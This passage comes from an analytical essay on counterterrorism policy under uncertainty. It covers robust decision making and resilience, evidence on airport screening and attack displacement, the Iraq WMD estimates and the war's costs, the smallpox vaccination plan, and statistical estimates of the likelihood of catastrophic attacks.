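Bracken counts warning as one of six ways to prepare for surprise. Another comes from Wohlstetter, who, as Bracken reads him, wanted nuclear forces that could survive a surprise attack. A third is agility, which is common in business. For example, cement companies that found demand very hard to predict invested in flexible deliveries instead of better forecasts. If warning is unlikely to be good, Bracken would spend the next dollar on one of the other five.

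He also argues that anyone building a warning system has to think about the officials who will receive the warnings. Suppose sensors and analysts detect 80% of coming attacks, officials act on half of the warnings, and half of those actions come in time. The system then stops 20% of attacks. Perfect detection would raise this to only 25%, but persuading officials to act on every warning would raise it to 40%. Governments spend hundreds of billions of dollars on warning technology, and the arithmetic suggests that some of the money would do more good elsewhere. (Acting on every warning would also mean acting on every false one, so 40% is not free.)

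Bracken's evidence that risk management works comes largely from other fields. Anaesthetists, for example, cut patient deaths from about 1 in 5,000 cases to 1 in 250,000 after they began to concentrate on patient safety. That improvement is impressive, but terrorists, unlike medical emergencies, can study the safeguards against them and look for ways round them.

### Planning for capabilities instead of scenarios

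Paul Davis (1989), in *National Security Planning in an Era of Uncertainty*, suggested that military planners divide a strategy into three parts: a core strategy, efforts to shape the environment, and hedges against uncertainty. He wrote the paper for a conference in September 1989, about six weeks before the Berlin Wall opened and the enemy the Pentagon had planned against for forty years began to disappear.

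Davis went on to develop capabilities-based planning, in which planners start from what their forces should be able to do in a wide range of circumstances rather than from one or two predicted wars. In the 1990s, the Pentagon sized its forces largely for two wars at about the same time, with Iraq and North Korea as the usual enemies. Forces designed around those scenarios might be very good at stopping tank columns but poor at other tasks. In 2001, the Defense Department announced that it would plan more around how an enemy might fight than around who the enemy might be.

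The same choice arises in defending a population. Suppose an attacker could use any of ten agents, each of which would kill 1,000 people. For the same money, the government can buy a vaccine that cuts deaths by 90% if he uses agent A, or extra hospital capacity that cuts deaths by 30% whichever agent he uses. Let *q* be the probability that an attack would use A. The expected number of lives saved in an attack is

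- vaccine: *q* × 900
- hospitals: 300

The vaccine is better only if *q* is above one third. If all ten agents are equally likely, the vaccine saves an expected 90 lives. Intelligence that raised *q* to 50% would raise that number to 450 and make the vaccine the better purchase.

The calculation so far assumes that the attacker does not react. If he learns of the vaccine and switches to another agent, the vaccine saves nobody. Even when *q* is 50%, a one-in-three chance that he does this reduces the vaccine's expected benefit to 300, the same as the hospitals'.

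A specific defence may still be worth buying if one agent is much worse than the others. Suppose agent A would kill 1,000 people and the next worst would kill 600. If the government buys a vaccine against A, an attacker who knows about it and wants the most deaths will use the second agent, so the vaccine saves 400 lives. If the government buys hospital capacity instead, he will use A and kill 700, so the hospitals save 300.

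### Testing a plan against many futures

The choice in this example depends on *q* and on what the attacker knows, and officials may have no good estimate of either. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes at RAND set out a method for such cases, called robust decision making, in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts using it start with a plan and look for the futures in which it fails, whereas they would usually decide what is most likely to happen and then find the best plan for it.

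RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* describes a cycle of four steps. Applied to the vaccine and the hospitals, they might go as follows.

1. **Structure the decision.** Officials and analysts agree on the aim, the options and the uncertainties. Suppose they want to save at least 250 of the 1,000 lives. They don't know whether *q* is 10%, 50% or 90%, whether the attacker will learn of the vaccine and switch, or whether hospital staff will come to work during an attack. If the staff stay at home, the extra capacity cuts deaths by only 10%.
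2. **Generate cases.** A computer calculates how each option performs under every combination of these uncertainties. Here there are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 futures, but a real analysis may have thousands.
3. **Discover scenarios.** The analysts look for what the failures have in common. The vaccine meets the aim in 4 of the 12 futures and fails whenever *q* is 10% or the attacker switches. The hospitals meet it in 6 and fail whenever the staff stay at home.
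4. **Weigh the trade-offs.** Officials compare the options and decide whether any of them is good enough. If not, the failures may suggest a new option, and the cycle begins again.

In this case, the officials might spend part of the hospital money on protective equipment for the staff. Suppose everyone then comes to work, but the remaining money buys only a 25% cut in deaths. The new plan saves 250 lives and meets the aim in all 12 futures. But when *q* is 90% and the attacker doesn't know about the vaccine, the vaccine would have saved 810 lives, 560 more than the new plan. Brown and Cox's rule would select the plan with the smallest worst-case expected loss, but in robust decision making the officials make this last judgement themselves.

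In *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty*, Lempert, Warren and colleagues (2016) applied the method to the mix of munitions the Pentagon should buy. They worried that existing planning might be vulnerable to "predictive failure". The method can also help find adaptive plans, which change as evidence comes in. In the example, the government could pay for the hospitals now and keep a vaccine design ready in case intelligence begins to point to A.

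A plan that meets the aim in all 12 futures does not necessarily have a 100% chance of success, because the count depends on which futures the analysts include. If they had added ten more in which the attacker is almost certain to use A and knows nothing of the vaccine, the vaccine would have met the aim in 14 futures out of 22 instead of 4 out of 12. The computer also can't test a plan against a future that nobody has described. The method is still useful, because people who disagree about *q* can agree that a plan fails if the nurses stay at home.

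### Anticipation and resilience

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky distinguished anticipation, which is predicting dangers and preventing them before they do damage, from resilience, which is the capacity to cope with unexpected dangers after they appear and to recover. He accepted anticipation where people know which danger is coming and what to do about it. Elsewhere, he thought it would use up resources on dangers that never arrive, so he preferred building up wealth, knowledge and other resources that people can use in any emergency.

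Wildavsky was writing mainly about technology and its regulation, and he thought that societies become safer through trial and error. This argument applies badly to terrorism, because attackers also learn from each trial and because suffering several nuclear attacks would be too harmful a way for any country to learn about them. His warning about misdirected prevention applies better to terrorism than to accidents, because an attacker can choose a danger that the planners did not anticipate.

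Besides anticipating attacks and building resilience to them, governments can weaken the attackers without predicting what they will do. *The Ecology of Terror Defense* (Keohane and Zeckhauser, 2003) compares terrorism to pollution that accumulates over time. A terrorist organisation has a stock of capacity (money, weapons, trained people, knowledge and popular support), and new capacity flows in. Governments have four tools.

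| Tool | Example | Need to predict the form of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce existing capacity | Destroying explosives laboratories | Small |
| Cut the inflow | Blocking funds | Small |
| Avert attacks | Searching airline passengers | Large |
| Limit the damage | Planning evacuations, or vaccinating | Small for evacuation, large for vaccines |

The first two tools work against every attack a group might make, but the government has to know which group to act against. Keohane and Zeckhauser assume expected damage rises faster than a group's capacity. If expected damage rises with the square of capacity, for example, halving capacity cuts it by three quarters.

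The costs of the first two tools suggest different timing. A military campaign has large fixed costs, such as moving troops and building bases, but searching one more camp adds comparatively little, so it makes sense to act thoroughly but only occasionally. Stopping a large weapons shipment is relatively cheap, but stopping every weapon and every dollar is very expensive, so a government should constantly make some effort to reduce the inflow without trying to eliminate it.

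Resilience is one way of limiting damage, the last tool, but not every way of limiting damage is a form of resilience. The vaccine against agent A, for example, works against only one kind of attack. Keohane and Zeckhauser cite research suggesting that mass vaccination right after a smallpox attack would lead to far fewer deaths than vaccinating only around the known cases. But a government can do this only if it predicted the threat of smallpox and prepared for it long before the attack.

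People's own precautions complicate all four tools. Keohane and Zeckhauser compare the danger in a crowded place to congestion on a road. Each extra person can make the crowd a more attractive target, just as each extra driver slows down the others. If a government makes a city centre safer and more people return to it, the larger crowd may cancel some of the benefit.

### Harms that leave nothing to recover

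Recovery is impossible after some attacks. If a weapon would otherwise kill a million people, a general measure that cuts deaths by 30% still leaves 700,000 dead. If a pathogen killed nearly everyone, there might be no institutions left to organise a recovery. An advocate of resilience can answer that some preparations keep a loss from becoming permanent. Governments can store food, and intelligence agencies can keep backup facilities so that one attack doesn't disable the whole system.

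Resilience helps with attacks that a society could survive, but for the worst ones prevention has to come first. Prevention does not require predicting the plot. Anyone who wants to cause a nuclear explosion needs nuclear material, so guarding the material works against all such plots, including those that no analyst has imagined. Resilience is then a second line of defence, and how much to spend on it depends on how much of the loss it could still prevent.

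### Setting priorities and paying for them

An instruction to "prepare for anything" can justify almost any purchase. Capabilities-based planning is supposed to avoid this by setting a fixed budget, so that planners have to compare what each capability would add across many situations. Extra hospital capacity that helps against ten agents may then rank above a device that helps against two. But the ranking also depends on how much each measure helps and how often each situation is likely to arise. *Conclusion* (Bracken, Bremmer and Gordon, 2010) also calls for the discussion to specify the likelihoods and consequences of different developments, so planners who prepare for surprise still have to estimate probabilities.

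The estimates can be cruder, though, because officials don't have to divide the chance of an attack among the ten agents. Suppose the extra hospital capacity costs $1 billion a year and any of the ten attacks would cause $100 billion in damage. If the capacity cuts the damage by 30%, it breaks even when the yearly chance of an attack of any kind is about 3.3%. Intelligence can help even when it can't identify a plot. In *Strategic Warning*, Jack Davis (2003) distinguishes tactical warning, which concerns a particular attack, from strategic warning, which is notice to leaders that the level or character of a threat is changing. Strategic warning may be enough for deciding how much general capacity to buy.

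General measures can still cost more than they are worth. Bracken doubts that it would ever make sense to harden shopping centres against terrorists, because the centres have to stay open to the public. Measures with everyday uses are easier to justify. If the hospitals' extra capacity also saves $400 million a year in natural epidemics and accidents, its expected benefit in an attack has to cover only the remaining $600 million, and the break-even probability of an attack falls to 2%.

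Spare capacity also looks wasteful in quiet years, so it can weaken over time, like the intelligence reforms that Betts described. The US government distributed tens of millions of respirators from its national stockpile during the 2009 influenza pandemic and had not replaced most of them when Covid-19 arrived.

Finally, an attacker can attack the general measures themselves. If all the hospitals depend on one computer network and he disables it, the government may lose its protection against all ten agents at once. Separate backups would reduce this danger but add to the cost.

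## What past precautions against terrorism achieved, cost and provoked

The last few examples assumed how well guards, vaccines and hospitals would work. Analysts have to estimate the effects of real precautions from records in which several things changed at once and the attacks that never happened do not appear. Aircraft hijacking has one of the longest records, and researchers have studied it closely.

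### Metal detectors at airports

In the late 1960s and early 1970s, some aircraft hijackers wanted to reach Cuba, some wanted a ransom, and some belonged to terrorist groups. President Nixon ordered airlines to deploy surveillance equipment in September 1970, according to the National Academies, and from January 1973 American airports searched passengers and screened them with metal detectors. Time's *American Notes Eureka Something Works* reported that five months had then passed without a domestic airliner hijacking.

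The economist William Landes estimated how many more hijackings there would have been between 1973 and 1976 if airports had not screened passengers and a hijacker's chance of being caught had stayed the same. He fitted a model to the years up to 1972 and projected it forward. *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005) reports his estimate as 41 to 67 hijackings in addition to the 11 that occurred.

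The detectors may not be the only reason hijackings fell. Landes, in *An Economic Study of US Aircraft Hijacking*, also noted that prison sentences for hijackers averaged almost 30 years from 1972 to 1974, and that 7 of the 68 hijackers since mid-1971 had died in the attempt, whereas none had died before then. Dugan and colleagues found that fewer hijackers headed for Cuba after Cuba made hijacking a crime.

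Stopping one hijacking may also have prevented others. In a 1986 study that Dugan and colleagues summarise, Holden estimated that each successful American hijacking for extortion led to two more attempts, with a median delay of 44 days. At that rate, a wave of hijackings grows as long as more than half of the attempts succeed, so screening could end the wave by pushing the success rate below half.

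Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, examined what terrorists did instead of hijacking aircraft. They studied quarterly counts of each kind of transnational terrorist attack (one involving people or places from more than one country) from 1968 to 1988. They combined two statistical techniques. Vector autoregression predicts the number of each kind of attack from the recent numbers of every kind, so it can detect a fall in hijackings that accompanies a rise in kidnappings. Intervention analysis adds a variable for each policy, typically zero before the policy begins and one afterwards, and estimates how much each kind of attack changed at that point.

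Researchers found that metal detectors reduced hijackings but increased kidnappings, other hostage-takings and assassinations. The University of Alabama's *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources*, an account of Enders's work, describes these attacks as replacing hijackings one for one. The shift may have led to more deaths, because kidnappings in the 1970s caused more casualties than hijackings, according to *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, 2023).

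In 2006, Lum, Kennedy and Sherley pooled five studies of airport security. On average, the studies found 6.25 fewer hijackings per unit of time and about 6.8 more attacks of other kinds, with no statistically significant change in the total, according to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime-prevention measures. Four of the five studies used data from between 1968 and 1988, so they are not independent tests.

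These figures don't show that the same people changed their methods. Intervention analysis may not separate the effects of the detectors from those of other changes that began at about the same time, and in October 1973 a war between Israel and its neighbours gave several groups new reasons to attack. But Bandyopadhyay and Sandler point out that the numbers of hijackings and other hostage-takings often moved in opposite directions from 1968 to 1990. Both can bring ransom, the release of prisoners and publicity, so a group could plausibly switch from one to the other.

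Dugan and colleagues provide a stronger reason for doubt. They had detailed records of 828 hijackings before 1986 and estimated how each policy affected the time until the next attempt. The policies significantly reduced hijackings by people with no terrorist purpose, but not hijackings by terrorists. Someone who only wanted to get to Havana is unlikely to have turned to assassination because he couldn't bring a gun on board. If most of the hijackers who gave up were like him, other people must have committed most of the additional attacks. Terrorist hijackings may also have fallen, but been too few for the analysis to detect the change.

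Some hijackers later got past the metal detectors by carrying non-metal items, and hijackings rose again between 1978 and 1981.

### When attackers move elsewhere

The United States fortified its embassies in 1976 and again in 1985. Enders and Sandler found that in the long run terrorists seized fewer buildings but assassinated more people. According to Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, terrorists attacked embassy grounds less often and diplomats outside the grounds more often. However, a summary of the 2006 review by Public Safety Canada concluded that fortifying embassies and protecting diplomats did not appear to reduce attacks on them.

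Attackers can also switch to an ally's building. START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, cites a 2003 case in which an al-Qaeda cell gave up its plan to attack the well-defended US embassy in Turkey and attacked a British consulate instead. The embassy's defences reduced American losses, but across both countries they prevented only the additional harm that an attack on the embassy would have done.

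Suppose a fraction *f* of the attackers stopped by a precaution attack something else, where they do a fraction *m* of the harm. The precaution then keeps

1 − (*f* × *m*)

of its apparent benefit. If all of them move and do 80% as much harm, as in the example of the stadium and the railway station, a fifth of the benefit remains. If half of them move and do 40% as much harm, four fifths remains. If all of them move to something deadlier, the precaution costs lives.

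Some later studies found little or no displacement. *A Time-Series Analysis of Terrorism* (Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall, 2018) tested whether tighter security inside the United States after September 2001 had shifted attacks to American targets abroad, and the evidence did not support this. *Incorporating Ideas of Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits into Evaluations of Counterterrorism* examined US government action against violent animal-rights and environmental groups. It also found no displacement, and several of the government's actions reduced other offences, an effect criminologists call a diffusion of benefits. Offenders may become more careful in general because they do not know how far a crackdown extends.

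Attacks on Americans abroad may have become deadlier, however. *A Deadlier Post-9/11 Terrorism Landscape for the USA Abroad* (2020) reports a 2018 study in which 23% of attacks on American targets abroad were fatal before October 2001 and about 64% afterwards. Excluding Iraq and Afghanistan, where the United States was at war, the rise was 18 percentage points instead of 41. A higher percentage doesn't necessarily mean more fatal attacks. If 23 of 100 attacks were fatal, and security then prevented 64 of the nonfatal ones, the same 23 would be 64% of the remaining 36.

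Precautions probably displace more attacks when attackers can get nearly the same result elsewhere without much more effort. A group that wants hostages, for example, can take them from a house instead of an aircraft. But a group inside the United States can't so easily start operating in another country when its target is guarded, which may be why Hsu and colleagues found no shift abroad.

Some attackers also stay with a target because it is guarded. *Target Hardening and Terrorist Signaling* argues that if terrorists attack to show their strength, better defences make a target more attractive to them, even if the attack fails. Mueller, in *Assessing Measures Designed to Protect the Homeland*, worries more about attackers who don't care which target they hit. He concludes that protection makes sense only in a limited number of cases, because there are almost unlimited targets and attackers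 can easily switch between them.

### Retaliation

Action against the attackers themselves can provoke more attacks. In April 1986, US aircraft, some of them flying from British bases, bombed Libya in retaliation for a nightclub bombing in West Berlin that had killed American soldiers. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler report that attacks on American and British interests then rose sharply for three months and returned to their earlier average in about a year. Enders and Sandler found that the Reagan administration's "get tough" policy, which included the raid, had no noticeable long-term effect on attacks against American interests.

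Israel's policy of demolishing houses had more complicated results. Keohane and Zeckhauser suggested in 2003 that destroying the homes of terrorists' relatives might discourage recruits. According to Stern and Wiener, Israel stopped the demolitions in 2005 because its analysts found that they inspired more terrorism. It resumed them in 2014. In *Counter-Suicide-Terrorism*, the economists Benmelech, Berrebi and Klor (2015) compared two kinds of demolition during the second Palestinian uprising. Suicide attacks fell immediately when the army destroyed the homes of suicide bombers and other operatives, but rose when it destroyed houses because of their location, whatever their owners had done. People can avoid the first kind of demolition by staying out of terrorism, but not the second.

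### The false alarm over Iraq

The March 2003 invasion of Iraq is the largest test of acting before there is proof. The United States and its allies cited the danger from weapons that turned out not to exist. The US government's Iraq Survey Group later concluded that Iraq had essentially destroyed its capacity for such weapons soon after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had closed its last biological weapons plant by 1996.

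American analysts had reasons to suspect Iraq besides their fear of missing another threat after September 2001. Feaver's list of weapons programmes that they had underestimated includes Iraq's twice, for 1991 and 1995. Iraq itself had claimed in the 1990s to possess several tons of the nerve agent VX.

In 2004, the Senate Intelligence Committee found that most of the key judgements in the agencies' joint estimate of October 2002 on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction were overstated or lacked support in the underlying reports. The agencies had assumed that Iraq had the weapons, so they did not tell the officers collecting intelligence to find out whether it did. They had not asked red teams to challenge this assumption, and after 1998 they had no sources of their own in Iraq reporting on the weapons.

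Lord Butler's inquiry found that the British government's public case for war left out many of the analysts' caveats. For example, the government claimed in a dossier that Iraq could use its weapons within 45 minutes, but did not explain that the original intelligence report concerned battlefield weapons.

It is hard to prove that earlier missed threats caused this false alarm. Butler was describing a general tendency of analysts to overestimate after a failure, and Stern and Wiener infer that it applied to the American agencies. An internal CIA analysis argued that the prewar assessment had been reasonable given the information then available. But whatever led the analysts to believe the weapons existed, they were unlikely to discover their mistake while nobody was looking for evidence against that belief.

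Even if Saddam Hussein had possessed the weapons, he might not have given them to terrorists. In October 2002, the CIA told the Senate committee that he appeared to be avoiding terrorist attacks on the United States, but would probably become less constrained if he decided that he could no longer deter an American invasion. If this was right, invading would have made such an attack more likely, and an analyst modelling his choices would have had to take that into account.

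### What the war cost

Stern and Wiener compare three estimates of the war's costs. William Nordhaus made his in 2002, and Davis, Murphy and Topel made theirs shortly before the invasion. Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec made the third in 2005, when they could use figures from the war itself.

| Estimate | Period | Costs | Benefits | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus, short war | Ten years | $99 billion | Not estimated | Deaths and injuries |
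| Nordhaus, long war | Ten years | $1,924 billion | Not estimated | Deaths and injuries |
| Davis and colleagues | About 30 years | $125 billion and 35,000 lives | $630 billion and at least 200,000 lives | Oil prices, the wider economy, any increase in terrorism |
| Wallsten and Kosec | 2003–2005 | $428 billion | $116 billion | Oil prices, the wider economy, any effect on terrorism |

In Nordhaus's long-war scenario, oil prices and damage to the wider economy added $1,169 billion to the cost, while in his short-war scenario the effects on oil prices and the wider economy saved $57 billion.

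Davis and colleagues found a large net benefit from the Iraq war. The financial savings came mainly from no longer having to contain Iraq and from spending less on homeland security. They also assumed that Saddam Hussein's government would have kept killing people at its past rate and that its successor would kill nobody. They did not count the benefit of seizing the weapons, and they forecast only $125 billion in expenses over about 30 years. Wallsten and Kosec counted $268 billion in war expenses already incurred by 2005.

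Wallsten and Kosec included the value of lives lost and saved, so most of their $116 billion in benefits comes from counting the lives of Iraqis whom the old government would otherwise have killed. Extending their estimate from 2005 to 2015 added $576 billion in costs and $313 billion in benefits.

The break-even formula shows how much the decision depended on the length of the war. Mueller and Stewart valued the losses from a nuclear explosion at Grand Central Station at $5 trillion. If that attack was the only danger and an invasion was certain to remove it, Nordhaus's short war would be worth its cost when the total chance of the attack was above 2%. For his long war, the chance would have to be above 38%. A forecast of the occupation's length could therefore have mattered as much as the intelligence about the weapons.

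Neta Crawford (2023), in *Blood and Treasure*, a report for Brown University's Costs of War project, estimated that the wars in Iraq and Syria had cost the US government about $1.8 trillion and that the total would reach about $2.9 trillion by 2050, including veterans' care. She did not count higher oil prices, other countries' spending or any benefits. Her total includes the campaign in Syria, for which the invasion of Iraq was only partly responsible.

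The war's effect on terrorism may be the most important omission from these estimates. Abu Musab al-Zarqawi's group fought the occupation and joined al-Qaeda in 2004. Its successor, Islamic State, seized Mosul in 2014 and carried out the attacks in Paris that killed 130 people in 2015. The Syrian civil war and the policies of later Iraqi governments also helped Islamic State grow, so not all of this harm can be attributed to the invasion.

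The war may also have had benefits that the estimates left out. In December 2003, Libya agreed to give up its nuclear weapons programme, and Bush administration officials credited the example of Iraq. Critics replied that Muammar Gaddafi had been seeking a deal since the Clinton administration.

### The smallpox vaccination plan

While preparing for the war, the Bush administration also worried that Iraq or a terrorist group might release smallpox, which a worldwide vaccination campaign had eradicated by 1980. The United States had stopped routine vaccination in 1972, so most younger Americans had no protection. In December 2002, the president announced that about half a million troops would receive the vaccine. The government hoped a similar number of health workers would volunteer, followed by up to 10 million other health and emergency workers.

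*A Model for a Smallpox-Vaccination Policy* (Bozzette and colleagues, 2003) estimated that vaccinating health workers across the country would kill about 25 people through side effects. It calculated that vaccinating these workers would prevent more deaths than it caused if the chance of an attack on a single building was above 22%, or if the chance of a very large attack through airports was above 0.2%. Dividing 25 by these thresholds implies that vaccination would save about 110 lives in the first attack and 12,500 in the second.

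Vaccinating the public as well would raise the deaths from side effects to 482, so the chance of an attack would have to be much higher to justify it. The comparison is unusually clear because the harm and the benefit are both measured in lives. But it assumes the attacker's choice of weapon is fixed, and Keohane and Zeckhauser warned that terrorists might respond to smallpox vaccination by switching to another weapon, such as anthrax.

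Few health workers volunteered, and by the end of October 2003, 37,901 civilians had received the vaccine, less than a tenth of the number the government wanted in the first stage. A committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health, later said that officials had never adequately explained the reasons for the programme. Because nobody would tell people how likely the attack was, they had little reason to accept a medical risk.

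The vaccine also had side effects that doctors had not expected. Casey and colleagues (2005), in *Adverse Events Associated With Smallpox Vaccination in the United States*, counted 21 cases of inflammation in or around the heart among the civilians, or about 1 in 1,800. They also counted 10 cases of restricted blood flow to the heart, such as heart attacks, though some might have happened without the vaccine. If 10 million people had been vaccinated, inflammation at the same rate would have affected about 5,500.

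The government also had a stockpile of smallpox vaccine to use after an attack, which exposed nobody to side effects in the meantime. It later paid to develop a safer vaccine, and Americans received more than a million doses of it when mpox spread in 2022. Those who favour preparing for surprise can point to this as a success, although the vaccine was useful only because mpox happened to be related to smallpox.

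### Roads, cockpit doors and laboratories

After September 2001, some Americans drove instead of flying. *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (Gigerenzer, 2006) estimated that this led to about 1,500 additional road deaths in the following twelve months. *Driving Fatalities after 9/11* (Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon, 2009) estimated that the total might be as high as 2,300. *Driving Under the Influence (of Stress)* (Su and colleagues, 2009) disputed the explanation. It found no nationwide increase in driving caused by fear of flying, but it did find more fatal accidents in the Northeast, which it attributed to stress.

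About 42,000 people a year were dying on American roads, so 1,500 more is an increase of less than 4%, and the estimate depends heavily on how many deaths the researcher would have expected otherwise. Most of the additional deaths would have resulted from the attack rather than the precautions. Airport screening would account only for deaths that resulted from people driving to avoid the queues.

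Stronger cockpit doors are probably the best example of a cheap success. Stewart and Mueller (2008) estimated in *A Risk and Cost-Benefit Assessment of United States Aviation Security Measures* that the doors cost $40 million a year. They assumed that an attack like September 11 would otherwise happen once a decade, killing 3,000 people, and that the doors removed a sixth of this risk. The doors would then save 50 lives a year, at $800,000 per life. By the same reasoning, air marshals cost $180 million per life saved.

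The one-sixth is a guess, but at $7 million per life, the doors would still be worth their cost if the attack came only once in about 90 years. Displacement is also less of a problem for the doors, because an attacker who can't enter the cockpit may still be able to destroy the aircraft but can't fly it into an office tower with thousands of people inside.

Cockpit doors strengthened to stop hijackers have contributed to at least one disaster. In March 2015, the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner locked the captain out of the cockpit. The captain could not break through the door, and the co-pilot crashed the plane into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

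In the autumn of 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States and made 17 others ill. Federal spending on biodefence then rose from well under $1 billion a year to several billion, and many more laboratories began to work with dangerous pathogens. In 2007, the Government Accountability Office told Congress that no federal agency knew how many high-containment laboratories there were.

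The FBI concluded in 2010 that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick, had sent the anthrax letters alone. He had killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. A National Research Council committee reported in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. The committee found the genetic evidence consistent with the anthrax having come from a flask in Ivins's care, but considered the link weaker than the government had claimed.

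If the FBI was right, the attack came from inside the defence programme, and the government responded by giving many more people access to such pathogens. Unless screening improves, doubling the number of people with access roughly doubles the chance that one of them will misuse it. Even if the FBI was wrong, more laboratories mean more opportunities for accidents. In 2015, the Defense Department discovered that an Army facility in Utah had been sending out live anthrax, which its staff believed they had killed, to dozens of laboratories over about a decade. These dangers count against the expansion, but they don't show that it was a mistake, because the new research may also have improved vaccines and treatments.

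### When precautions backfire

Fear of Iraqi weapons contributed to both the smallpox vaccination plan and the invasion of Iraq, but the mistake did far less damage in the vaccination plan because the government could halt it. The government vaccinated civilians in stages, learned about the heart complications and stopped before vaccinating millions of people. It could not undo the invasion when it didn't find the weapons. Officials who must act on weak evidence therefore have good reason to start with measures they can abandon.

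The other serious failures harmed people who had not planned an attack, or gave new power to people inside the defence. The occupation of Iraq and the demolition of houses because of their location gave people new grievances. Stronger cockpit doors probably did not drive anyone to join a terrorist group, but they allowed the Germanwings co-pilot to lock out the captain and crash the plane. Planners who consider only how outsiders would respond to a precaution will overlook insiders like him.

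Researchers could answer some of the questions about displacement with better data. *Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies*, a summary of the 2006 review, reports that the reviewers found only seven moderately rigorous evaluations among more than 20,000 studies of terrorism. In 2025, Marchment, Clemmow and Gill were still planning to map the evidence on protecting crowded places (*Situational Crime Prevention Measures to Prevent Terrorist Attacks Against Soft Targets*).

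American airports began screening all passengers at about the same time, so researchers had no unscreened American airports to use for comparison. A government could instead introduce a new defence in randomly chosen cities a year before the others. Researchers could then compare the two groups of cities and look for new attacks at unprotected sites nearby. They would also need records of failed and abandoned plots, which agencies often keep secret, and captured documents or interrogations that show why a group changed its target.

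This would work for common attacks, but not for catastrophes. Suppose a major attack happens on average once a decade, and a precaution halves that rate. Over 40 years, the expected number of attacks falls from four to two. Even if the precaution did nothing, there would be about a 24% chance of two or fewer attacks.

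## How likely a catastrophic attack is, and how anyone could know

Catastrophic attacks are so rare that nobody can measure how well a precaution prevents them, and it is hard to estimate how likely they were without it. Analysts have tried to estimate that likelihood from the record of smaller attacks, the few groups known to have sought weapons of mass destruction, and expert opinion.

### Extrapolating from smaller attacks

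Seismologists estimate how often very large earthquakes happen partly from how often smaller ones do. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) used a similar approach to study whether an attack as large as the one on New York on 11 September 2001 was a freak event or something the rest of the record gave reason to expect. They used a database of 13,274 attacks worldwide between 1968 and 2007 that killed at least one person. The New York attack killed 2,749 people in their data, and the next largest killed about 500.

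Their method works roughly as follows.

1. Remove the New York attack from the record.
2. Make a new list of the same length by drawing attacks from the record at random, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
3. Fit a curve to the attacks on the new list that killed at least ten people.
4. Use the curve to calculate the chance that at least one attack would kill 2,749 people or more.
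5. Repeat this 10,000 times and average the results. Their spread shows how much the answer depends on which attacks happened to be in the record.

One of the curves was a power law, in which every tenfold increase in deaths makes attacks rarer by the same factor, about 25 in this record. An attack that killed at least ten people therefore had about a one-in-2,600 chance of killing 2,749 or more, as the attack on New York did. Among the 994 attacks with at least ten deaths, the expected number at least that large was about 0.38, and the chance of at least one was 1 − *e*^−0.38, or 32%. The full method gave similar figures for the power law and lower ones for two curves that fall faster at the highest death tolls.

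| Curve | Chance of at least one such attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, fitted from ten deaths upwards | 30% | 20–41% |
| Power law, starting point also estimated | 35% | 18–67% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 6–17% |

Statistical tests could not show which curve was right, so Clauset and Woodard gave a range of 11% to 35%. They concluded that the size of the attack was not a statistical fluke. That seems fair, because the pattern in the data available in 2000 already suggested that terrorists could kill thousands of people in a day.

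The method is much less useful to a particular government. For attacks in economically developed countries, the estimate was 3% when the curve's starting point was left open and 23% when it was fixed at ten deaths. The forecast chance of another attack as large as the one in New York between 2012 and 2021 also depended on how many deadly attacks there would be worldwide. It was 19% to 46% with 2,000 attacks a year and 4% to 12% with 400. The actual number had risen from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, mostly because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

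No single terrorist attack killed that many people in those ten years. This hardly helps us choose between the curves, because at 2,000 attacks a year the log-normal gave an 81% chance of no such attack and the power law gave 54%.

### Why the curve cannot be followed far

The calculation treats the sizes of attacks as independent draws from one fixed distribution, like rolls of the same dice. Clauset and Woodard say it would be foolish to believe this in a strong sense, and the behavior of both attackers and defenders gives reason to doubt it. The hijackers of 2001 succeeded partly because people on board expected a hijacker to negotiate. Passengers on the fourth aircraft learned by telephone what had happened to the others and fought back, so the method began to lose its effectiveness within about an hour.

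*Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014) gives an example of how badly a historical record can mislead. As of 1864, no sitting US president had been assassinated, so a forecast based only on the past would have predicted no assassinations in the next forty years, but there were three.

Attacks far larger than any on record are harder still. If the power law continued to a million deaths, the chance of such an attack over forty years would be about one in 10,000. But for international attacks alone, each tenfold increase in deaths made attacks only about 8.5 times rarer, and continuing that curve gives a chance of about one in 240. (Because 8.5 is less than ten, expected deaths would also keep growing as the analyst included larger attacks, which is the problem Weitzman described.)

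Neither figure is very reliable. The curves are based mostly on bombings, shootings and fires, but an attack that killed a million people would almost certainly require a nuclear or biological weapon. Data on how often a bomb kills 20 people rather than ten can't be used to estimate how hard those weapons are to make.

### What Aum Shinrikyo tried to do

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo provides more direct evidence about that difficulty. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, it began as a Tokyo yoga studio and had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, first predicted the end of the world and later decided that his followers should hasten it. The cult had millions of dollars to spend on unconventional weapons, and the head of its biological programme had done doctoral research in virology.

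Between 1990 and 1993, members of the Aum Shinrikyo cult repeatedly sprayed material in and around Tokyo that they hoped would cause mass death. Nobody appears to have fallen ill, including members who accidentally exposed themselves. The cult had more success with chemical weapons. On 20 March 1995, it released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo underground. Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* puts the toll at 13 dead and more than 5,500 injured.

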